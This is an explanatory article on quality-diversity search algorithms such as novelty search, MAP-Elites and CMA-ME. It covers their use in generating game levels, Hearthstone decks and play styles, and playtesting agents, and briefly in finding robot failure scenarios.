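# From generating game levels to finding agent failures: quality-diversity search in games and in safety testing

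## How quality-diversity search works and where it came from

Quality-diversity (QD) search is a family of algorithms that look for a collection of good solutions that differ in ways the user chooses beforehand. While an ordinary optimiser might return only the fastest robot design it could find, a QD algorithm returns the fastest tall and heavy robot, the fastest tall and light one, the fastest short one, and so on. Game researchers have used these algorithms to make varied levels and computer players with varied styles. More recently, robotics researchers have used them to look for situations in which a robot or a learned control program fails. Variety is useful there because an engineer learns little more from a hundred copies of one failure than from the first.

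### Making game content by search

Procedural content generation means making game levels, items or other content by algorithm instead of by hand. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) traces the practice back to *Rogue* (1980) and *Elite* (1984). Players want content that works, such as a dungeon whose exit they can reach, and content they have not seen before. The paper attributes much of the backlash against *No Man's Sky*, a 2016 space game with generated planets, to worlds that looked too much alike.

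Many generators build a level in one pass by following rules. This is fast, but each run produces one level, and the next may be very similar. Search-based generation instead makes a batch of candidates, scores them, keeps the better ones, alters those slightly, then repeats the scoring and selection. The method comes from evolutionary computation, where the score is called "fitness" (or, more plainly, the objective), a random alteration is a "mutation", and mixing two candidates is "crossover".

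A run of search-based generation normally ends with the single fittest candidate. A designer who wants fifty levels could run the search fifty times, then check the results by hand for near-duplicates. Quality-diversity (QD) search, which Gravina and colleagues class as a branch of search-based generation, aims to produce a varied set in one run.

### Rewarding difference alone

The idea grew out of a flaw in objectives rather than a wish for variety. Sometimes the path to a solution first leads away from it, and a search that rewards only visible progress never takes that path. Researchers call such problems deceptive. In a woven finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers straight apart doesn't free them, and you have to push them together first.

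Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed to drop the objective altogether and reward only behaviour that differs from what came before. Their algorithm, novelty search, keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. Each new candidate x then gets a score equal to its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, both in that archive and among the current candidates:

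ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. No term refers to the goal. The program looks at the goal only to know when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried this on a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze with dead ends close to the exit. An evolved neural network steered the robot. The objective-based search scored each network by how close to the exit the robot finished, while novelty search scored it by how far the robot finished from where earlier robots had. On the harder of two maps, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while the objective-based search succeeded in 3, about as many as random selection (4).

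That large gap depended on the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley opened them, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for objective-based search. A robot could now end up somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search seems to be useful only when most of the new behaviors available are ones that somebody cares about.

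### Keeping competition among similar solutions

Novelty search also cannot discard bad solutions on its own, because it does not measure quality. This hardly matters in an enclosed maze, where robots that keep reaching new places eventually reach the exit, but it is a serious problem when evolving the bodies of virtual creatures, because a search for new shapes can fill up with creatures that do not move at all.

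Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, therefore brought performance back in, but had each creature compete on movement only against creatures of similar build. If ants competed directly with cheetahs, whose bodies are better suited to fast travel, the search would discard the ants long before it found a good one. Under novelty search with local competition, an ant has to beat only other ants. According to Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, the final population held 1,000 different species, from slow and massive four-legged creatures to light one-legged hoppers.

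However, the best creature under local competition performed worse than the best one under open competition. The population has a fixed size, so effort that goes into new niches leaves less for the leading one.

### MAP-Elites, step by step

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, got a similar effect with a much simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites, which uses a grid instead of distances to neighbours. The user supplies an objective, f, and a set of measures, m. The objective scores each solution's quality as a single number. The measures, also called behaviour characteristics, descriptors or features, are the properties along which solutions should differ. Dividing each measure into ranges produces a grid of cells, called the archive. Each cell holds at most one solution, its elite, which is the best found so far within that cell's ranges.

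The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Seed the archive with random solutions, using steps 4 to 6 to place them.
2. Select one elite at random, with the same chance for each.
3. Alter a copy of it, by a random change or by mixing it with another elite.
4. Evaluate the result, usually in a simulator, and record its objective value and its measures.
5. Find the cell to which those measures belong. It need not be the parent's cell.
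6. Compare. If the cell is empty, store the newcomer; if not, store it only if its objective value beats that of the current elite.
7. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out or the archive is good enough.

Much of the algorithm's strength comes from step 5, because an altered copy of one kind of solution is often a good example of another kind. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of elites in one experiment, most parents came from the same region of the grid as their offspring, but full lineages passed through many distant regions. A search restricted to one cell would have had none of those intermediate solutions to build on.

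The formal version is short. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, writes θ for the list of numbers that describes a solution. The objective f turns θ into one non-negative number, and the measures m turn the same θ into k numbers, which fix the cell. With M cells, and θᵢ for the elite of cell i, the aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

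J = f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_M),

where an empty cell counts as zero. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, introduced the total as a yardstick for comparing algorithms, under the name QD-score. The usual companion figure is coverage, the share of the archive's cells that hold a solution. (Mouret and Clune leave out cells that no solution can fill, which makes the figure fairer but requires a guess about which cells those are.)

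### A small archive by hand

Suppose a designer wants platform-game levels that differ in how many enemies and gaps they have. The objective is the percentage of the level that a test player completes. Dividing each measure into three ranges gives nine cells. In this invented example, the archive starts with four elites, which score 90, 60, 70 and 30 percent.

| | 0–4 enemies | 5–9 enemies | 10–14 enemies |
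|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 gaps | 90 | 60, then 80 | empty |
| 3–5 gaps | 70 | empty, then 45 | empty |
| 6–8 gaps | empty | 30 | empty |

At the start, coverage is 4/9, or 44%, and the QD-score is 90 + 60 + 70 + 30 = 250.

The algorithm selects the level that scores 90, which has three enemies and one gap, and adds four enemies. The test player completes 80% of the new level. With seven enemies and one gap, the new level belongs in the top middle cell, and it replaces the elite there because that elite scores only 60. The QD-score rises to 270 and coverage stays at 44%.

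Next the algorithm selects this new elite and adds three gaps. The player now gets only 45% of the way through the level, but the cell for seven enemies and four gaps is empty, so the algorithm keeps the level. Coverage rises to 5/9, or 56%, and the QD-score to 315.

A third attempt removes two gaps from the level that scores 70, leaving two enemies and two gaps. The player completes 85% of the new level, which beats four of the five elites in the archive. The algorithm still discards the new level because it falls in the same cell as the fifth elite, which it does not beat.

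MAP-Elites alters candidates without guidance, whereas later variants such as CMA-ME steer the search by how much each candidate improves the whole archive. In Nikolaidis's account, that improvement is the candidate's objective value minus the value already in its cell, so the two successful changes above improved the archive by 20 and 45.

In this example, a mediocre level in an empty cell added more than twice as much to the QD-score as a clear improvement in an occupied one. The same score can come from a few excellent elites or from many weak ones. Scores from different grids are not comparable, because a finer grid has more cells to add up.

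More important, the sum treats every cell alike. Pugh and colleagues state that the whole approach assumes all parts of the space of behaviours are equally important. The search will therefore spend time looking for a level with fourteen enemies even if the designer would never release one. It also does nothing to preserve variety in properties outside the chosen measures. If two levels have the same counts of enemies and gaps, the search keeps only one of them, even if they play quite differently.

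Empty cells are also hard to interpret. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can stay empty because no solution could fill it, or because the search did not find one that would. The archive looks the same in both cases. This is a minor nuisance for a designer, but a serious limit for someone who fills an archive with failures, because an empty region does not prove that the robot is safe there.

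The creature experiment suggested that collecting varied solutions lowers the quality of the best one. Mouret and Clune found the opposite when they evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", with the networks' wiring cost and modularity as measures. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, and random sampling on coverage and on the quality of the elites. Its single best network was also better than that of the conventional algorithm, which was designed only to find the best network.

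They suspect that deception explains this, and the maze results make that plausible. Keeping many odd solutions helps even a user who wants only one good one when the direct route leads to a dead end, but is more likely to be a drawback when the direct route works. The retina result still deserves some caution because Mouret and Clune labelled their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo every experiment in it.

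### From walking robots to games, and partly back

QD search came to games largely from robotics, although Mario levels are now a familiar showcase for it. Novelty search had its best-known success with a simulated robot in a maze. Cully and Demiris describe an intermediate algorithm that then built collections of gaits for a virtual six-legged robot, letting it walk in every direction. Building these collections was at least five times faster than optimising each gait separately. MAP-Elites first appeared as a component of a system for damaged robots, in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014). Mouret and Clune wrote their general account the following year, partly because people already using the algorithm had asked for a paper to cite.

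The damaged-robot experiment shows what an archive was originally for. The robot had six legs, and 36 numbers described how it moved its joints. The objective was walking speed, and the six measures were the proportion of time each leg spent on the ground. Each measure was divided into five values, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million evaluations in simulation, which took about two weeks on one multi-core computer, the archive held around 13,000 gaits, filling roughly 83% of the cells.

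Cully and colleagues then tested the physical robot with four kinds of damage: a shortened leg, an unpowered leg, one missing leg, and two missing legs. A standard hand-designed gait dropped to about 0.04 metres per second. Using the archive, the robot tried a promising gait, revised its predictions for that gait and similar ones, and tried another. It typically found a working gait after about eight trials and a little over a minute, with median speeds between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second. A single best gait would have been little use here, but the archive held thousands of alternatives, including some that barely used the missing leg.

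Researchers later applied the method to games. Mouret and Clune had already suggested evolving chess programs, with win rate as the objective and aggressiveness of play as one of the measures. A 2019 survey by Gravina and colleagues lists card decks, shooting patterns, dungeons and Mario scenes made with versions of MAP-Elites. It also includes map sketches and spaceships from generators that built directly on novelty search instead and did not use a grid.

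QD search came partly from robotics, and roboticists later used it to search for test scenarios instead of robot behaviours. In the damaged-robot work, each solution was a way of walking, and a high objective value meant that the robot did well. In the testing that Nikolaidis describes, the robot's control program stays fixed and each solution is a scenario, meaning an environment and the behaviour of any people or other agents in it. To find failures, the search uses the negative of task performance as its objective, so a high value means that the robot did badly.

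His running example is a robot arm that puts a cooking pot back on the stove after a person has emptied it. The search varies the positions of the objects and the behaviour of a simulated person. The measures include how rationally the person acts and the distance from pot to stove. In one scenario, the distracted person leaves the boiling water in the pot, the stove is far away, and the arm reaches the limit of its strength and drops the pot. That scenario scores highly and goes into the archive under "low rationality, long distance".

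## Game levels that can be finished and that differ

In their 2019 programme for making game content with QD search, Gravina and colleagues treat playability as a pass-or-fail minimum standard, meaning that some player must be able to complete the level. Players disagree about whether a level is also entertaining or challenging.

QD search suits this split because the designer can make difficulty a measure and then choose among easy, middling and hard levels in the archive. With an ordinary optimiser, the designer would need a formula for what makes a level good, including how hard it should be, which few designers can write. *Talakat* (Khalifa, Lee and colleagues, 2018) recommends turning the debatable properties of levels into measures and leaving only playability in the objective.

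### What "good" and "varied" meant

In *Searching for Good and Diverse Game Levels* (2014), Preuss, Liapis and Togelius tried to define "good" and "diverse" for strategy game maps. They used Sentient Sketchbook, a design tool in which a person draws a rough map on a small grid and a program suggests alternatives. Each tile is a base, a resource, open ground or an obstacle. A map counts as playable if open paths connect all the bases and resources.

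A good map was one with a high average over six scores. Three measure how close resources are to a base, how much safe ground surrounds each base, and how much exploring it takes to find the other bases. The other three measure how evenly the bases share each of those advantages. Only playable maps could be scored, and they were rare. About 30,000 of a million random maps with 64 tiles were playable, compared with 13 of a million with 256 tiles.

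For "diverse", Preuss and colleagues tried several definitions. The simplest counts the tiles that do not match. For two maps i and j of width w and height h,

d(i, j) = (1/wh) · Σ P(i, j), summed over all tile positions,

where P is 1 if the maps have different types of tile at that position and 0 if they agree. By this count, two maps can be far apart even though one is just the other shifted sideways by a tile. Preuss and colleagues also compared maps by their six quality scores, and by 20 visual features such as symmetry and the clustering of obstacles.

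The choice of definition changed what the search produced. On the large maps, an evolutionary algorithm that looked for separate regions of good maps did best when it used the visual features. Its six representative maps were on average 0.138 from their nearest neighbours, compared with 0.111 for an algorithm that restarted from random maps. Their average quality was slightly lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.64. On the small maps, the two methods did not differ significantly in variety.

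Novelty search did surprisingly badly. On the large maps its results were only 0.047 apart, although it was the only method that rewarded playable maps solely for being different. Preuss and colleagues suspect that most offspring of playable maps there were unplayable, so the search kept returning to the same few playable maps.

### Keeping broken levels as parents

A search that deletes every unplayable level also deletes levels that are one tile away from being excellent. An older genetic algorithm, FI-2Pop (short for "feasible-infeasible two-population"), keeps unplayable levels in a separate population. It selects levels that satisfy all the constraints by how well they score on the objective, and the rest by how close they come to satisfying the constraints. If an altered copy of an infeasible level satisfies every constraint, it moves to the feasible population. Constrained MAP-Elites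 keeps both populations in every cell of its archive, so an altered copy can land in a different cell from the original, a different population, or both.

Khalifa, Lee and colleagues devised this combination for bullet-hell games, in which the player dodges a very large number of projectiles. They describe each level in a language called Talakat, as a short script of "spawners", invisible objects that emit bullets or more spawners. The team first tried ordinary MAP-Elites, but some scripts created millions of spawners in a fraction of a second, which made the search too slow to be useful.

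The constraints dealt with that problem and its opposite. A script could not exceed a maximum number of spawners, and at least ten bullets had to be on screen for more than half of the level. The objective, rather than the constraints, measured playability by how long a planning agent survived. The agent used A*, a standard algorithm that looks ahead through possible moves and explores the most promising first.

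The measures were how often the agent had to change its movement, how many bullets came close to it, and how much of the screen the bullets filled. Khalifa and colleagues ran the search for 24 hours with each of nine versions of the agent. They varied its dexterity by forcing it to repeat moves for a few frames, and its strategy by allowing it 40, 60 or 80 milliseconds to plan each frame. The more dexterous agents survived levels that required more changes of movement, so the search could produce levels that should be too hard for a clumsy player but manageable for a nimble one. Planning time had no noticeable effect on any measure, and how much of the screen the bullets filled was a poor guide to difficulty.

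Playability itself became a constraint a year later. Khalifa, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Computational Level Design*, built short Mario scenes out of 14 vertical slices from the original game. A scene entered the feasible population only if an A* agent finished it. If the agent failed, the scene went into the infeasible population, with the share of the distance covered as its score. Finished scenes then competed on simplicity:

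f = 0.2 · (1 − H(X)) + 0.8 · (1 − H(X̄)),

where H is entropy, a measure of disorder, X stands for the types of tile in the scene, and X̄ for the changes from one tile to the next horizontally. The larger weight on the changes favours scenes that look orderly from left to right.

Eight yes-or-no measures recorded what happened while the agent played, such as whether it jumped, stomped on an enemy or collected a coin. That makes 2⁸ = 256 cells. According to Gravina and colleagues, the search filled about 100 of them on average. Some of the others are impossible, because Mario cannot stomp on an enemy without jumping.

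The agent in this work had won the 2009 Mario AI competition, but it still made mistakes and could finish a scene on one attempt and fail on the next. In a related experiment, Khalifa and colleagues looked for scenes that require a particular skill by running a normal agent and a handicapped one, then keeping the scenes that only the normal agent could finish. A player could finish one of the scenes meant to require running without running, by waiting for a winged turtle to land. The handicapped agent had failed because it walked forward at once and died when the turtle landed on it.

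Playability can also be checked without an agent that plays the level. *Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2019) adds constrained MAP-Elites to a tool for drawing dungeons. A dungeon counts as feasible if a path leads from its first room to every other open tile. This check takes little computation and always gives the same answer for the same dungeon, but it doesn't test whether a player could survive the monsters along the path.

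The objective combines the placement of enemies and treasure with the mix of corridors and chambers. The designer picks two measures at a time from a list of five. These include symmetry, similarity to the designer's own drawing, and the number of routes connecting the doors. A grid of suggestions appears within seconds, and each edit to the drawing changes the next suggestions.

In one test, the elites had an average objective value of 0.87. Another test used symmetry and the number of small set pieces, such as ambushes and treasure rooms, as its measures. Its grid had eight empty cells after 3,722 generations and two after 5,864, and the cell for the highest values of both measures was still empty after 7,088. Alvarez and colleagues had not yet studied how designers used the tool, and they planned to add a playing agent to its evaluation.

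### Making playability the objective

The largest of these level-making experiments used a different kind of generator, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One turns a list of random numbers into a level, and the other learns to tell those levels from human-made ones. After training, each possible list of numbers, or point in the "latent space", gives a level in roughly the human style, so a search can alter the numbers instead of the tiles. Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, brought this idea to game levels from work on artificial fingerprints. They trained their GAN on a single Mario level and described each new one with 32 numbers. Levels made this way can still be badly built, and *A Novel CNet-assisted Evolutionary Level Repairer and Its Applications to Super Mario*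 (2020) gives broken pipes as an example.

Volz and colleagues searched for one level at a time with a chosen property. In *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network* (2020), Fontaine, Liu and colleagues searched for a whole archive. They trained a similar GAN on 15 human-made levels, again with 32 numbers as its input. The objective was the percentage of a scene that the same competition-winning A* agent completed, so an unfinished scene could stay in the archive until the search found a better one to replace it.

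They filled separate archives for three sets of measures.

- **Tiles and enemies.** One measure was the number of enemies, from 0 to 25. The other was the number of "sky tiles", meaning blocks, coins and other objects above a certain height, from 0 to 150. With a cell for each whole number, the grid had 151 × 26 = 3,926 cells.
- **Mechanics.** These were the eight yes-or-no measures from the earlier Mario scenes, which gave 256 cells.
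- **Similarity in style.** Two measures recorded how far a scene differed from each of two human-made scenes. The calculation, tile-pattern KL-divergence, compares how often small arrangements of tiles occur. This grid had 60 × 60 = 3,600 cells.

### Two levels and one cell

Whether playability is the objective or a constraint makes a large difference. Suppose two levels each have 40 sky tiles and six enemies, so they compete for the same cell. Level A is tidy, but one gap is a tile too wide for the agent. Level B is cluttered, but the agent can finish it.

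| | Level A | Level B |
|---|---|---|
| Share completed by the agent | 85% | 100% |
| Disorder of tile types, H(X) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Disorder of horizontal changes, H(X̄) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Simplicity | 0.76 | 0.52 |

If the objective is progress, as in the study by Fontaine and colleagues, level B scores 100 and level A scores 85, so the archive keeps B and drops A.

With playability as a constraint and simplicity as the objective, the search keeps both levels. Level A goes into the cell's infeasible population, and level B becomes the feasible elite with a simplicity of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52. Later the search picks level A as a parent and by chance produces a level with a narrower gap. The agent finishes this new level, which still has 40 sky tiles and six enemies. Its simplicity is still about 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.76, so the new level replaces level B.

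The archive that used progress as its objective had lost the tidy level's parent, so the search would probably never have produced the tidy level. Even if it had, the tidy level would have scored 100%, the same as level B, and a new level needs a higher score to take the cell. Under this objective, all levels the agent can finish get the same score, whether they are good or dull. Fontaine and colleagues could accept this because they relied on the GAN for style and on the measures for variety.

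### What the Mario searches found

Fontaine and colleagues compared five ways of searching the latent space. Random search drew lists of numbers from the distribution used to train the GAN. CMA-ES, an ordinary optimiser, searched only for scenes that the agent could complete. The three QD algorithms were MAP-Elites, a "line" version of MAP-Elites that also nudges an altered elite towards another elite, and CMA-ME. Each algorithm had 20 runs of 10,000 evaluations for each set of measures, for a total of 300 runs of about seven hours each.

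| Algorithm | Coverage, tiles and enemies | Cells with a completed scene | QD-score | Coverage, mechanics | Coverage, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 11.1% | 8.35% | 385.1 | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| CMA-ES | 8.0% | 7.44% | 308.6 | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| MAP-Elites | 19.4% | 15.15% | 692.5 | 8.8% | 15.5% |
| MAP-Elites (line) | 18.9% | 15.31% | 682.7 | 8.2% | 15.4% |
| CMA-ME | 21.5% | 16.35% | 776.8 | 9.4% | 17.4% |

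The third and fourth columns also refer to the archive for tiles and enemies. On that archive, CMA-ME filled about 840 cells and CMA-ES about 310. The agent completed a larger share of the CMA-ES scenes, 93% compared with 76% for CMA-ME. A designer would still get more than twice as many completed scenes from CMA-ME because it found so many more overall. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells suggests that the agent got about 92% of the way through CMA-ME's average elite, so it probably got a good part of the way through most of the scenes it didn't finish.

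Even so, nearly four-fifths of that grid stayed empty. Fontaine and colleagues had set its limits from the most extreme values in a trial run, so it included combinations that the GAN may be unable to generate, such as 150 sky tiles and 25 enemies in one scene.

No algorithm did much better than random search on the eight mechanics. CMA-ME filled 9.4% of the cells, about 24 of 256. Fontaine and colleagues mainly blame the agent, which runs for the right-hand edge as fast as it can and ignores coins. The training levels did not help either, since they covered only 20 cells and the agent collected no coins or mushrooms in any of them.

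However, the agent cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2019 search for Mario scenes used the same agent and the same eight measures and filled about 100 cells. That search also used ten times as many evaluations and assembled its scenes from slices instead of generating them with a GAN, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference mattered. A GAN that imitates levels without a certain feature could plausibly make that feature harder to find.

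Even when the measures varied as intended, they did not always reflect what a player would do. One scene with many sky tiles looked like a climbing challenge, but the agent ran underneath and finished without reaching most of them.

### Whether people noticed the difference

Fontaine and colleagues then tested whether people saw the variety recorded in the archives. They recruited participants online and kept only those with at least intermediate video game experience, but none of the participants played the scenes.

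In the study of difficulty, 91 participants watched videos of the agent playing ten scenes, which the researchers had picked evenly from the archive for tiles and enemies. They rated how hard each scene would be for a human player, from 1 to 7. Scenes with more sky tiles and more enemies got higher ratings, as the researchers had predicted. With both counts rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the estimated effect was 4.35 for sky tiles but only 0.94 for enemies. (The effect of enemies is also less certain than the paper's p-value of 0.001 suggests, since the reported t-statistic of 2.48 corresponds to about 0.013.)

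Fontaine and colleagues explain that the agent hurried through the levels and mostly ignored enemies. Most participants said the frequency and length of jumps influenced their ratings most. Enemies would probably matter more to a person playing the levels. The study shows that viewers could see a difference in difficulty, but they watched only one, unusual player.

Another 1 to 7 scale was used by 86 participants to rate how similar ten other scenes looked to each of the two human-made ones. For both, scenes that were further away by the tile-pattern calculation looked less similar. This is better evidence than the difficulty ratings, because people can judge how a level looks without playing it. But ten scenes is a small sample of an archive with hundreds.

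### What the designers assumed

In all of these generators that use a playing agent, a program stands in for the human player. If the agent is clumsy, the generator rejects levels that people could finish, and if it is very precise, the generator accepts levels that few people could. Using nine agents in Talakat was a sensible response because it at least made the skill level explicit.

Another way to check that a level can be finished is to search every possible course of play. Khalifa and colleagues considered this in 2019 and thought it impractical even for a game as simple as *Super Mario Bros*. It can work for smaller games. *Representing and Generating Levels Over Time through Playtrace Reconstructive Partitioning* (2026) measures playability with a solver that visits every distinct state of a level until it has found all the solutions. This shows whether a solution exists, but not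 whether a person would find it. *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (2026) still uses a simplified playing agent to decide which levels are playable.

The designers also assumed that they knew which properties should vary. Sometimes they were wrong, as with the amount of screen that bullets fill in Talakat. Gravina and colleagues call the choice of measures a core challenge, because many measures make the space too large to search well, fine divisions are hard to fill, and coarse divisions can hide interesting levels.

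Recent work tends to use several definitions of variety at once. *Expanding Horizons of Level Diversity via Multi-objective Evolutionary Learning* (2025) uses one player-centred diversity score and another based on level content, with playability as a separate objective. The 2026 work with the exhaustive solver counts different solutions as well as different tiles, so it detects levels that look different but play the same way.

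The assumption that every cell is worth filling is reasonable for a designer browsing levels. A symmetrical dungeon full of ambushes may be useless, but it might also give the designer an idea, and if it doesn't, the designer can switch to other measures.

Finally, a bad level was supposed to do little harm. Preuss and colleagues explain when this holds. If a person chooses from a set of suggested levels, the best ones matter and the bad ones only waste a glance. If a game generates levels during play, average and worst-case quality matter much more because a player may get stuck in a bad level, though even then the only harm is a spoiled game.

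Gravina and colleagues also proposed in 2019 that QD search could help debug game-playing programs by producing varied levels that are demonstrably playable but that a given program fails to beat.

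## Game-playing agents with different styles

QD search can generate players as well as levels. Each solution is then a set of rules or numbers that controls how a program plays, and the measures describe what the program does in the game. Researchers working on *Hearthstone*, an online card game, searched first for decks of cards and then for ways to play a deck.

### Hearthstone decks

In *Hearthstone*, two players each bring a deck of 30 cards and try to reduce the other's health from 30 points to zero. Playing a card uses "mana", and players tend to play cards that need little mana early in the game and cards that need more later. The two card sets available at the game's launch alone allow about 1.42 × 10³⁵ possible decks for each class of hero.

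*Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries* (Fontaine, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used the average mana cost of a deck's cards and the variance of those costs as measures. The variance distinguishes a deck of medium-cost cards from one that mixes low-cost and high-cost cards. The objective was the difference in health between the players at the end of a game, summed over 200 games. This only approximates success at winning, since a deck that wins narrowly can score below one that wins less often but by large margins. The researchers preferred it to win rate because win rate doesn't show how close each game was.

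They also changed the grid. Many decks have similar costs, so if all cells had equal width, some would be crowded and others nearly unused. Their version of MAP-Elites moves the cell boundaries after every 100 decks, so that each range of a measure holds about the same share of the decks found so far. This makes coverage less informative, because the boundaries are adjusted to fit the decks already found.

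The team ran the search for three classes of hero, each with an aggressive style of play ("aggro") and a more patient one ("control"). The best aggro decks had low average costs, as human players would expect. For two of the three classes, strong control decks appeared across a wide range of costs.

Some cards appeared in nearly every elite deck despite the pressure for variety, which suggested they were too powerful. The researchers weakened six of these cards, strengthened a rarely used one, and ran the search again.

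| Card | Change | Type of deck | Share of elites before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunwalker | Attack reduced by 3 | Control paladin | 99% | 28.8% |
| Earthen Ring Farseer | Cost raised by 2 | Aggro hunter | 96.5% | 25% or less |
| Explosive Shot | Cost raised by 2 | Control hunter | 70% | 83% |
| Silverback Patriarch | Attack raised by 2 | Control hunter | 25% or less | 97% |

Explosive Shot became more common after an increase in its cost made it worse. One explanation is that a card's cost also affects the measures, so raising the cost moves a deck towards cells where there may be less competition. Another is that the playing program is short-sighted and benefits from having to hold the card until there are more targets. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it changed all the cards at once. Fontaine and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on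 the one program that played the games. A designer could use these results as leads to check, but probably not as a reason to change a card.

### Hearthstone strategies

Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space*, kept the deck fixed, using a difficult one from a top-ranked human player, and searched for different ways to play it. A small neural network with 104 adjustable weights scored the state of the game, and the simulator used those scores to choose a sequence of actions each turn, so changing the weights changed the style of play.

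The measures were the average number of cards in hand and the average length of a game in turns. Aggressive strategies are meant to end the game quickly, while control strategies prolong it. The objective was again the difference in health, but against six strong decks from the earlier study.

This paper introduced CMA-ME, the algorithm that later did best on most of the Mario archives. It runs several searches at once, and each draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the 104 weights. Candidates that fill an empty cell rank first, followed by those that beat an existing elite, in order of improvement. The search then shifts and reshapes its distribution towards these candidates. If nothing in the batch improves the archive, the search restarts from a random elite.

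Each algorithm had five runs of 50,000 candidates, and each candidate played 200 games.

| Algorithm | Best win rate | Cells filled | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 43.4% | 16.5% | 15,275 |
| MAP-Elites | 48.6% | 21.2% | 30,122 |
| CMA-ME | 64.1% | 28.9% | 63,396 |

CMA-ME more than doubled the QD-score of MAP-Elites but filled only about a third more cells, so its elites must also have been better on average. More than 70% of the grid stayed empty, and the researchers found it hard to vary the length of games.

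CMA-ES searched only for the single best strategy, but the one it found was the weakest of the three. Fontaine and colleagues suspect deception, in which early success leads a search away from better solutions. The first strategies that win any games are probably aggressive, so an ordinary optimiser may settle on them before it finds strategies that control the board. Their other experiments fit this explanation, since CMA-ES found the best single solution on a smooth mathematical function with one peak, where successive improvements lead to the top.

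Agents can also keep their different styles on new levels. *Generating Diverse and Competitive Play-Styles for Strategy Games* (Perez-Liebana, Guerrero-Romero and colleagues, 2021) used MAP-Elites to tune a planning program for the turn-based game *Tribes*. The program stayed competitive in different styles across many levels outside its training set.

### Agents that test a game

To test a game, a developer needs players who do different things in it, including some who don't try to win. In *Using a Team of General AI Algorithms to Assist Game Design*, Guerrero-Romero, Lucas and Perez-Liebana (2018) proposed a team of agents with different goals and skill levels. One agent might try to win while another explores or collects items.

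Guerrero-Romero and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *MAP-Elites to Generate a Team of Agents that Elicits Diverse Automated Gameplay*, then used QD search to assemble such teams for three simple arcade games. Each agent tries out moves in simulation and values the state S that they lead to with a weighted sum:

H(S) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

where each h rewards one aim, such as winning, exploring, killing monsters or collecting items. The search alters only the weights w.

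The possible measures included winning, score, kills, items and the share of the map explored, while the objective was speed. If two agents land in the same cell, the faster one stays, even if it finished sooner only because it died. Keeping the faster agent saves computing time, but it could remove a tester that survives long enough to reach an unusual part of the game.

The search produced 33 archives of 4 to 49 agents each. Three agents from one archive for *Zelda*, a dungeon game with a key, a door and six monsters, show how much agents could differ. The figures are averages over 100 plays.

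| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 92% | 6% | 0% |
| Score | 5.7 | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| Share of map explored | 70% | 96% | 35% |
| Monsters killed | 2.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Interactions with objects | 38 | 150 | 1,411 |

A team of agents chosen by win rate would leave out B and C. But B covers almost the whole map, and C bumps into objects far more often than a sensible player would, which could help find faults in how those objects respond.

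The variety of agents depends on the aims the researchers write by hand. In *Butterflies*, the simplest of the three games, adding an aim that rewarded interaction with new objects raised the number in one archive from 10 to 49. The method is also slow because each candidate must play about 100 times before its averages are reliable enough to place it in the right cell. A time limit stopped the searches for the two harder games after 100 and 125 rounds instead of the planned 250.

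Guerrero-Romero and Perez-Liebana suggested using the teams to find bugs, but this experiment only generated them. The 2023 article *Beyond Playing to Win* added tests on other levels and an exploratory attempt to detect design flaws. Its agents pursue particular goals but don't necessarily play as people do, so they are better suited to finding a door that doesn't open than to judging whether a level is fun. Goodman, Wallat and colleagues, in *A case study in AI-assisted board game design*, likewise conclude that AI playtesting can complement human testing but not replace it.

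The search can also vary the game instead of the player. A method in *AI and Games Proceedings* (2021) changes a game's parameters and sorts the resulting versions by how a program plays them.

### Hanabi partners

In *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), Canaan, Togelius and colleagues generated varied players to test another player. *Hanabi* is a cooperative card game in which you see everyone's cards except your own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and the team scores up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Regular partners develop conventions about what a hint means, but these can fail badly with a stranger. In earlier work that the paper cites, independently trained agents scored 20 to 22 points with copies of themselves but 0 to 5 with one another.

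Testing how an agent plays with unfamiliar partners therefore requires a supply of them. If developers know the test partners, they can tailor an agent to them, but keeping the partners secret makes results hard to reproduce. Canaan and colleagues preferred to publish the program that generates partners and create a new set for each experiment.

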